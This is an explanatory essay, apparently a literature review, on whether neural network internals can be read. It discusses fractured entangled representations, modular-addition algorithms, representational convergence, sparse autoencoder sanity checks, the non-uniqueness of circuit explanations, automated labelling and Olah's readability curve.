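The two skull networks have little in common inside. The evolved one becomes symmetrical in its early layers and stays that way, and it has separate units for the overall outline and for features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its unit pictures are distinct, and the rest are copies being passed to a later layer. The trained network has many more distinct pictures, and most are irregular patchworks with fine ripples that look nothing like a skull. The two sides of its pictures do not match until the output layer.

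Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights in small steps, redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, every weight produces meaningless distortions. In the trained apple, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The researchers illustrated each network with the sweeps that showed it most favourably, but they published all the other sweeps too.

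They call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what a single one could, such as the two matching halves of the skull. It is entangled because mechanisms for independent properties interfere with one another, as with the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent properties apart.

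The trained network might have been just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that don't match its individual units. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its main directions of variation, and the pictures looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that gives the same kind of result however the layer is rotated. These changes still altered the evolved network's skull in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape. A hidden rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the test doesn't cover curved rearrangements. The trained networks were also disorganised when all their units used ReLU.

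### Small networks, single pictures and human choices

These results show that ordinary training can miss a readable solution even when one exists. It is much less certain how often this happens elsewhere. The study analyses three pictures, and each network has to draw only one. Training covers the whole picture, so there are no new inputs on which a network would do better by using the symmetry than by learning each side separately. As future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually handles symmetry with a single mechanism.

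Human selection is a bigger problem for the comparison. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures from randomly altered networks, so a network was more likely to have descendants if changes to its weights produced recognisable, interesting variations. The weight sweeps test for almost the same property. Training by gradient descent did not reward this property, because the loss measured only how well the network drew one fixed picture.

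Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of learning. The skull image's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and later generations inherited that symmetry. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, without human guidance, evolved networks to reproduce target images taken from Picbreeder. These networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals. So aiming at a fixed target may matter more than whether evolution or gradient descent is used.

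*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) partly isolates the effect of human choice. It repeated the Picbreeder experiment, but vision-language models, which process both images and text, chose the pictures. This produced a network that draws a skull. Changing its weights gave fairly smooth variations, most of which still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. A fairly orderly network can apparently emerge without people making each choice, although the models had learned from human data.

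Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are also fractured and entangled. One of their examples is GPT-3 (2020), which correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese, a mistake GPT-4 no longer made. Outputs are weak evidence either way, because an error can have many causes and the skull example shows that perfect outputs can hide internal disorder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two networks can agree on all the observed data but disagree once someone intervenes on their internal variables.

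### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

A later paper, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), reports that gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. The layered design that Kumar and colleagues used may therefore partly explain the poor result for the skull.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept that design and added a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the first network's activations into a few numbers and then rebuilds them. The first network is penalised when the rebuilt activations are inaccurate, so it has to match the picture using activations that are easy to compress. In successful runs on the butterfly, more hidden units were symmetrical and several clearly showed its main shape. Other random starting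 weights gave less orderly results, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask whether the internal difference has practical consequences. Networks often lose earlier abilities when engineers train them on something new, and the two researchers suspected that entanglement was partly responsible. Their simplest test uses the function y = |x|. A network can compute it exactly as

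f(x) = v(a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)),

with all three weights equal to 1. The slope is va on the right and vb on the left. Suppose we train this network only on positive x, towards a slope of 0.25. Then v and a shrink together to 0.5, while b stays at 1 because its unit is inactive, so the left side becomes half as steep. Training the right side back to a slope of 1 restores v and a, and the left side recovers without any examples of its own.

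Lehman and Stanley ran 20 such cycles on larger networks, changing the slope in small steps because big jumps damaged even the hand-built networks. The hand-built networks kept the left side much better than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent. But they did worse than the trained networks when the temporary target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry.

The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained networks over 30 cycles when the temporary picture was a variation that suited them, such as a skull with an open mouth. All the networks forgot badly when the temporary picture was a skull with an X painted on one side. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, even though they still drew the same picture at the start.

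This is fairly good evidence that networks with equal outputs can differ in useful ways. It is better evidence about entanglement than about fracture, because a fractured network could pass the test too. If the two sides of |x| had separate output weights, training on the right side would not change the left. The evidence would also be stronger if it came from independent groups, but Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both the skull study and *Are UFOs Real?*.

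### Adding numbers on a clock

Pictures leave room for argument about what counts as a skull's natural parts. Arithmetic leaves less, and small transformers trained on modular addition, where 9 + 5 makes 2 on a clock, provide some of the best-understood examples of a learned algorithm. The network that Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied adds modulo 113. Its Fourier-based method places each number on circles and adds angles using the trigonometric identities

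cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score proportional to cos(30°·(9 + 5 − c)). This cosine is 1 for c = 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

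That margin is narrow and would be far narrower with 113 numbers. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Suppose our clock has a second circle, on which each hour advances 150°. The correct answer again scores 1 on this circle, but its neighbours score −0.87, so their total falls to zero. The best wrong answers now total 1, while the right one totals 2. Nanda and colleagues found five important speeds in their main network.

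Such networks often show grokking, which means they learn their training examples quickly but only begin to solve new ones much later. In a typical case from Sheppard and colleagues, a transformer trained on division modulo 97 learned the training problems within 1,000 steps, then needed about 79,000 steps to solve 99% of the rest. Its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and then rose suddenly.

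The internal change is more gradual. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised answers, then developed the trigonometric algorithm alongside them while its accuracy on new sums was still poor. In a late clean-up phase, weight decay removed the memorised part. Both mechanisms gave the right answers on the training sums, but the memorised one required extra weight and interfered with new sums. Accuracy jumped during this phase, after most of the algorithm was in place. Sheppard and colleagues similarly saw faint, partial versions of the final patterns in their network long before it solved new problems.

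Ordinary training could turn a fractured solution into a unified one through clean-up. Kumar and colleagues consider this but doubt that it is reliable, because grokking depends on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. However, weight decay is not strictly necessary. Sheppard and colleagues trained eight networks without it, and all eventually solved new division problems, after a median of about 1.26 million steps, compared with 98,000 with it.

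Their compression penalty shortened the process further. Added to weight decay, its most effective version cut the median from 98,000 steps to 8,000. The penalty encouraged regularity in how the transformer moved information between symbols, without specifying any algorithm. Some versions also helped when the second network was random and untrained, so part of the benefit may come just from limiting the number of ways activations can vary.

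### The same circle, a different algorithm

Finding circles in a network is not enough to identify the algorithm that uses them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found networks that also place numbers on circles but add them by a different method. They called this new method the Pizza and the trigonometric method the Clock.

The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the positions of the two numbers, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. These pairs all add up to 2 on a twelve-hour clock:

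| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 7 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | none | 0 |
| 11 and 3 | 1 o'clock | 0.50 |

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has its own line, like the cuts in a pizza. To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, because twice 7 and twice 1 both come to 2 on the clock. ReLU units can approximate this because |cos θ| − |sin θ| roughly follows cos 2θ.

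The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal. The Pizza score for each answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(δ/2)|, where δ is the angle between the two numbers. Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, as it does in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network.

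Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza depends largely on its architecture. The Clock multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and a transformer's attention heads make this multiplication easy. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza when they fixed attention so that it only averaged its inputs. As they increased the strength of attention from this version to the usual one, networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock, at a point that also depended on layer width. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once.

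So even on a task with one correct answer, where training succeeds completely, a change in architecture can change the algorithm. The two algorithms still have a lot in common, and a researcher who compared only the first layer would see the same kind of circle in both networks and could reasonably conclude that they worked alike.

### Do representations converge?

Evidence from larger networks suggests more internal similarity. Simon and colleagues count representations shared across models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of the world; in this analogy, a photograph and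 its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both representations and calculating the share that are the same. This works even when one network processes pictures and the other processes their captions. Image networks that did well on a wide range of tasks tended to have more neighbours in common with one another, and better language models tended to have more in common with image networks.

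They offer three reasons to expect this. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, just as asking for colour and size as well as shape ruled out most placements of the eight objects. Larger networks are more able to find a good shared solution if one exists. If training favours simple solutions, that should narrow the choice further.

The strength of this agreement is open to interpretation. Scores between language and image networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is well above chance, since unrelated networks would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among a thousand inputs, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the gap is noise rather than real difference. They also note that pictures and text carry different information, and that the networks might agree because researchers tend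 to build similar kinds of systems.

How similar two networks look inside depends heavily on the measure. Suppose one network places six images along a line in pairs, at positions 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21, and another swaps the second and third pairs. Each image keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the networks agree perfectly by that measure. But the distances between the pairs' midpoints are 10, 20 and 10 in the first network and 20, 10 and 10 in the second, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

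In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. For example, if two networks are wide enough to have at least as many units as there are test inputs, a linear map can usually fit one network's activations to the other's exactly, even if the activations are random. They corrected for such effects by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling how inputs were matched between the two networks.

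After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on overall geometry disappeared, as did the agreement about how far apart neighbouring inputs are. Networks still agreed about which inputs are neighbours, even when one network processed pictures and the other text. The paper proposes a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Two networks would both place cats near other cats, for example, but their overall maps of animals, vehicles and buildings could differ.

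Other measures can understate similarity. Longon and colleagues consider scores that match single units in one network with single units in another. If one network has a unit for each feature and the other has a unit that mixes three features equally, the best match has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, although both networks contain all three features. When they used sparse autoencoders to separate the features in their toy models, the score rose sharply for models with 16 or 32 units but fell for models with 8 units, perhaps because they had learned fewer features in common. Separating the features also raised the score in the deeper layers of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights.

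### Natural abstractions

If capable networks do converge, they might converge on concepts that people could also use. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the researcher John Wentworth, makes this claim about learners in general. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and discards the rest. In symbols, if X is the full state of an object and Y is something far away from it, the summary f(X) is good enough when

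P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

The trillions of atoms in a gear matter very little to the rest of a machine once we know the gear's angle. Similarly, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit by treating its star as a single point with a mass.

The argument for the hypothesis is that these summaries depend more on the world than on the observer. Noise wipes out most details over a distance, so any efficient predictor should end up tracking what remains. People do this, and training on similar data should push a network to do much the same. There is also some direct evidence. Image networks with different architectures develop similar detectors for curves and edges. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, has a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

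Some of the counterexamples come from people. Polynesian navigators crossed the same ocean as modern sailors, using concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow. Defenders can retreat to a weaker claim, that there is a limited set of useful abstractions and different cultures choose different ones. This is more plausible, but it gives less reason to expect that a network will learn the ones people know. Quantum mechanics predicts experiments extremely well, but physicists took a long time to find good ways of thinking about it.

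Standard image classifiers are another counterexample. Geirhos and colleagues found that these classifiers tend to label a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people see a cat. One reply is that people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world, where shape is more useful than it is in still photographs. That may be right, but the hypothesis then depends heavily on the network having data like ours. The network also needs similar things to predict. In the four-object example, the scrambled property s·c would be the natural abstraction if red circles and blue squares floated and the other two objects sank.

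### Shared structure that people cannot read

Networks can agree with each other without having concepts that make sense, although agreement is often taken as a sign that they do. Rotating a representation leaves all its distances and neighbours unchanged, so two networks can get a perfect similarity score even if neither has a single readable unit. Neural collapse produces the same regular simplex in many classifiers, even when the labels are random and the corners don't represent meaningful categories.

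Adversarial examples are images with changes too slight for people to notice that cause a network to give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered training images in this way and relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat, so the new training set looked mislabelled to people.

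A fresh network trained on these images alone did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The faint patterns therefore carried real information about the classes, since the new network had nothing else to learn the correct labels from. Networks with other architectures pick up similar patterns, which helps explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools another. These shared features are useful for prediction, but people cannot see them in the images.

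## Once components are found, can a person read them?

The faint patterns behind adversarial examples are useful to networks but invisible to people. Interpretability researchers more often work with components that look readable, such as directions found by a sparse autoencoder that seem to stand for legal terms or DNA sequences. To read a network using these components, researchers need to know that the components came from training, that their labels are right, and that together they explain what the network does.

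### Readable parts in networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both trained language models and versions with random weights. The trained models came from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the random versions, the researchers replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. A language model wrote labels for 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where its entry was active. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest size, but the gap was narrower for larger models.

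As a control, researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Label scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that the readable entries found in random networks come from the words' fixed input vectors. In a random network, a word such as "serendipity" always enters as the same vector, and the fixed random weights leave a recognisable trace of it in later layers. An autoencoder can find that trace, and the label "the word serendipity" predicts well when it will appear.

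Multiplying activations by a random matrix preserves their sparse structure. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and only a few entries of z are non-zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few active features along new directions. In toy models, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers also preserve this sparse structure, or even add to it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

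So these components may be present in the network rather than produced by the autoencoder, and they may be easy to read. But their organisation comes from language, not from training. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything organised.

A cruder measurement did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, entries from later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, entries at every depth tended to be active on only one word or a few. So Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. They also cite a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, may not correspond to anything in the input as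 simple as a rare word.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each dictionary entry is active, and its decoder holds the entries' directions. The researchers trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, keeping either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

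The table gives the share of the activations' variance that each dictionary reproduced, and a score for editing facts. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The two columns of results come from different autoencoder designs.

| Dictionary | Variance reproduced | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
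| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The label scores were also close, at 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for one whose directions were kept near their random starting values. When the researchers picked the single best entry for recognising a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, a dictionary with completely random directions did as well as a trained one in some settings. A dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so some will match a concept by chance.

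The milder version is not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that value. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature, so training can still bring a direction much closer to a feature than chance would. The dictionaries with fully random parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. The experiment is strong evidence that the usual scores cannot show that a dictionary has found real features, and weaker evidence that trained dictionaries contain nothing real. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not judging sparse autoencoders in general.

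### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Korznikov and colleagues also built a test in which they knew the right answer. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries.

When every feature was equally common, three of the types reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (3 out of 3,200 in one case). The fourth type, TopK, which keeps the same number of entries active for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four reproduced 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. So sparse autoencoders can recover the true features, but a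 good reconstruction does not show that they have done so.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, but researchers can check whether different dictionaries agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be split further. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added entry improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

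Larger dictionaries also tend to merge features. In the earlier example of red and blue circles and squares, a dictionary with entries for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" needs two active entries to describe a red circle. A dictionary of the same size with an entry for each of the four combinations needs only one. Autoencoders are trained to keep few entries active, so they favour the combinations even when shape and colour vary independently. With three shapes and three colours, merging needs a larger dictionary, with nine entries instead of six.

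To find merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the labels of an entry's parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Writing a direction as a sum also doesn't prove that the network builds it that way, and a single Einstein feature may well be useful to a model.

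Leask and colleagues accept that dictionaries may be useful without being canonical, and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Some defenders would want more than a useful dictionary, because if its size determines whether "Einstein" is one component or several, part of the apparent organisation reflects the researcher's choice.

Better data might reduce the choice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If its assumptions hold, the method provably recovers whatever varies separately in the data. It cannot tell sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

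### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when the components are the network's own units, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, the function in the two-switch example. The network was small enough to list nearly every explanation that would meet current standards.

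They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then asked which logic gates each circuit's units could represent, and found an average of 535.8 consistent answers per circuit.

The switch network shows how such ambiguity can arise. Its unit h₁ counts the switches that are on. We can read it as "at least one on" by drawing a line between 0 and 1, or as "both on" by drawing the line between 1 and 2. Only the first reading works there, because h₂ already means "both on", and if h₁ meant the same, neither unit would distinguish one switch on from none. Larger networks have more units and more places to draw lines, and fewer of the readings conflict.

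Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested each match by replacing some activations with values from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches to the network in total.

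As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. This fits the earlier finding that a network has less freedom when it must produce more outputs.

These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about what the network computes, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units. They also point out that their networks are tiny and very unlike language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

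Matching becomes easier still if researchers look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of units. They then need a mapping φ that translates activations into variables. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that sufficiently powerful mappings can align a network with any algorithm. A simplified argument shows why, for an algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network:

1. Suppose a layer gives every input a different activation vector. Then φ can work like a lookup table. It sends each vector to the values that the algorithm's variables take for that input, plus some extra numbers to keep the inputs apart.
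2. Now change one variable to a value taken from another input. If no real input produces the resulting combination, φ is still undefined there. We can pair the combination with any unused activation vector that leads the later layers to the output the algorithm requires.
3. Repeat this for every possible change. The network now passes every test, provided that enough different vectors lead to each output.

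The match gives no information about the network, because it comes entirely from how φ was constructed. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations. But they are then assuming that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and will miss any that it stores differently.

Defenders can reply that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues recount how Makelov and colleagues objected that a popular method might work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misdescribe the network. Wu and colleagues answered that the method's explanations still allowed researchers to predict and change the model's behaviour. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

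The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two formulations agree in every case, while two readings of a network may agree only on the inputs someone has tested. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that looked right on its test set but proved brittle on other kinds of input.

### Scoring the labels

At one label a minute, one person would need about 30 working weeks to label the 73,728 entries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels. In the original method, which Bills and colleagues published in 2023, one model receives pieces of text along with a component's activations and writes a short description. Another model receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the activations. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This test is close to the definition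 of a readable component, except that a language model takes the place of the person.

In versions that need less computation, the second model predicts only whether a component is active. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 pieces of text where the entry was active and 50 random ones where it was not. Guessing would score 0.5, so an average of 0.90 looks excellent.

A label can pass this test and still describe the component poorly. For example, an entry that is active only on European capitals, in one text per thousand, might get the label "place names". If one text in ten mentions a place, the label correctly covers all 50 active texts and wrongly covers about five of the 50 random ones, for a score of 0.95. But someone who used the label on ordinary text would expect the entry to be active a hundred times as often as it is. Adding texts about Tokyo or Texas to the test would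 expose the problem, but random texts seldom provide enough such cases.

Images pose a further difficulty, because most language models used for this job read text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model then inferred a label from the captions and activations of five images, and used the label to predict the activations for ten others. The study covered three types of autoencoder, three image networks and three sets of photographs.

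The dictionaries reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the networks' activations, but the average correlation for the labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one setting, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the labels there did carry information. Other popular measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with the label scores or with one another.

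A component may score low because captions leave out visual detail, or because the labelling model misses a pattern that the captions do describe. Most of the labels were also generic. Chiaburu and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of the problem comes from the features themselves. The same limitation applies to text, where a better labeller might find a description that today's models miss.

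They also gave people the same kind of task for two entries that the language model had linked to branches and water. Most participants identified the right concept, but their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Participants were better at identifying roughly what a component responds to than at predicting how strongly it would respond in each part of a new image. Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, so this is weak support for using a language model in place of human readers.

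Even an accurate label describes only when a component is active. The network may not use that component, just as it may not use the information that a linear probe finds. Changing the activations is a stronger test of use, but it also has limits. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse more often, those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. But other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the same activations may respond differently to a new trick for getting around it.

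Some components may have no good label only because people have no word for them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes have to coin one. They cite a study by Schut and colleagues in which chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts drawn from a chess-playing network. People can therefore be taught to understand some of what a network has learned. But grandmasters are exceptionally well prepared to learn such concepts, and chess moves are easy to check.

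### From labelled parts to the whole network

Even if every entry in a dictionary had a correct label, the dictionary would still leave out part of the network's activity. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary had 128 times as many entries as their smallest, but its reconstruction error was only 58% lower. The final doubling in size reduced the error by about 6%.

When the researchers replaced the real activations with the largest dictionary's reconstruction, this did only 2% as much harm to the model's predictions as setting the activations to zero would. But zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even 2% of that harm could matter.

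Some of the missing activity is meaningful. The smallest dictionary had no "make sure" entry, and its error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where that entry was active in a larger dictionary. The larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52 on the same inputs. Someone reading the smallest dictionary would find no label showing that anything was missing.

There are also many labels to read. The largest dictionary used about 44 active entries, on average, to describe one token's activations at one layer. If the next layer needed as many, there would be 1,936 possible connections between the two sets. Most may be negligible, but someone has to find out which ones matter before the labels can serve as an explanation.

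In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a more general reason to doubt that readable parts will produce a readable whole. They think people can understand a system only if it has a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Many books give advice on it, but however many rules a player learns, there is still a lot of useful information in the rest.

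They argue that broad competence should be even harder to compress, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones, and they know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. A network that matches human performance needs such knowledge too, so no short description of it could also be a working model. Researchers had shrunk image classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not readily below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

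A trained network may not allow a summary like those of physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that such summaries work for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each part of a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime of experience, and the weights of a trained network similarly store what it learned from its data.

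The argument is persuasive about short summaries of a whole network, but less so about reading one. A hundred words on each of 30,000 objects would come to three million words, about as long as thirty novels. Nobody could keep all of that in mind, but anyone could look up the entry on balloons. If a network's knowledge were stored in separate parts with accurate labels, a person could likewise consult the parts relevant to a question. Whether a large network's knowledge is organised this way is a separate question from how much of it there is. Lillicrap and Kording's point about compression also fits the best successes so far. Researchers could describe the whole method of the modular-addition network because clock arithmetic has a short description.

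Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that it may prove too complex for people but not for future AI systems. For now, they recommend studying how networks learn, since an engineer needs fewer than a hundred lines of code to define an image classifier that learns. But much the same code can train a network to recognise birds or tumours, so nobody could predict from the code alone what a particular unit will respond to.

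## Do models become easier to read as they grow or improve?

Researchers have read small networks, such as those trained to do modular addition, in far more detail than large ones. That gap may narrow by itself if networks become easier to read as they grow or improve. If they become harder to read, methods that work on small networks may fail on the most capable ones.

### The valley of confused abstractions

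The best-known guess is a curve by Chris Olah. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) presents it with Hubinger's own account of the reasoning. The curve plots how easily people can read a model against how strong the model is. It starts high, because very simple models such as linear regression have coefficients that are easy to understand. It then drops into a "valley of confused abstractions", where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah expected it to fall again around human-level performance, as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

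The rise in readability would make sense if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and capable learners converge on concepts that people share. Hubinger doubts the final fall because he thinks it assumes that people read the models unaided. With enough help from AI, he thinks, readability might keep rising or at least level off.

Olah later asked people not to take the graph too seriously. In the discussion under another post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he explained that he had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition from his experience with image networks. For handwritten digits, he found a network with no hidden layer easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer very hard. Large convolutional networks for small images were perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet was noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 was easier still. He said these observations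 were neither rigorous nor systematic.

The same post reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who worked out the modular-addition algorithm. He said that single-layer transformers are easier to read than large ones, which is "completely unlike images". One could reply that one-layer transformers belong on the first downward slope, and that larger language models have not yet crossed the valley. But one could explain away any decline this way, however long it lasts. The reply also doesn't answer Nanda's main point, since the smallest image networks with hidden layers were hard to read, unlike the smallest transformers.

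Olah accepted that images and language may differ, and listed several possible causes of the pattern he had seen. Weak models may lack the capacity for the right concepts, as he first thought. Networks trained on small, easy datasets may overfit, which seems to make features less readable. Or the later image networks may have had less superposition. He suspected a mixture of causes for images, but thought superposition was the main cause in language models, whose features are typically much sparser. If overfitting is the cause, harder data should make features more readable even if the network stays the same size, whereas if superposition is the cause, extra units should help.

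A commenter suggested a different vertical axis, the total amount of behaviour that people can explain. We can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it doesn't do much. A larger model could have more readable parts in total even though they make up a smaller fraction of the whole.

### Guessing which image activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured readability by testing people. They had reason to expect readability to improve with scale, because image networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units and so may need less superposition.

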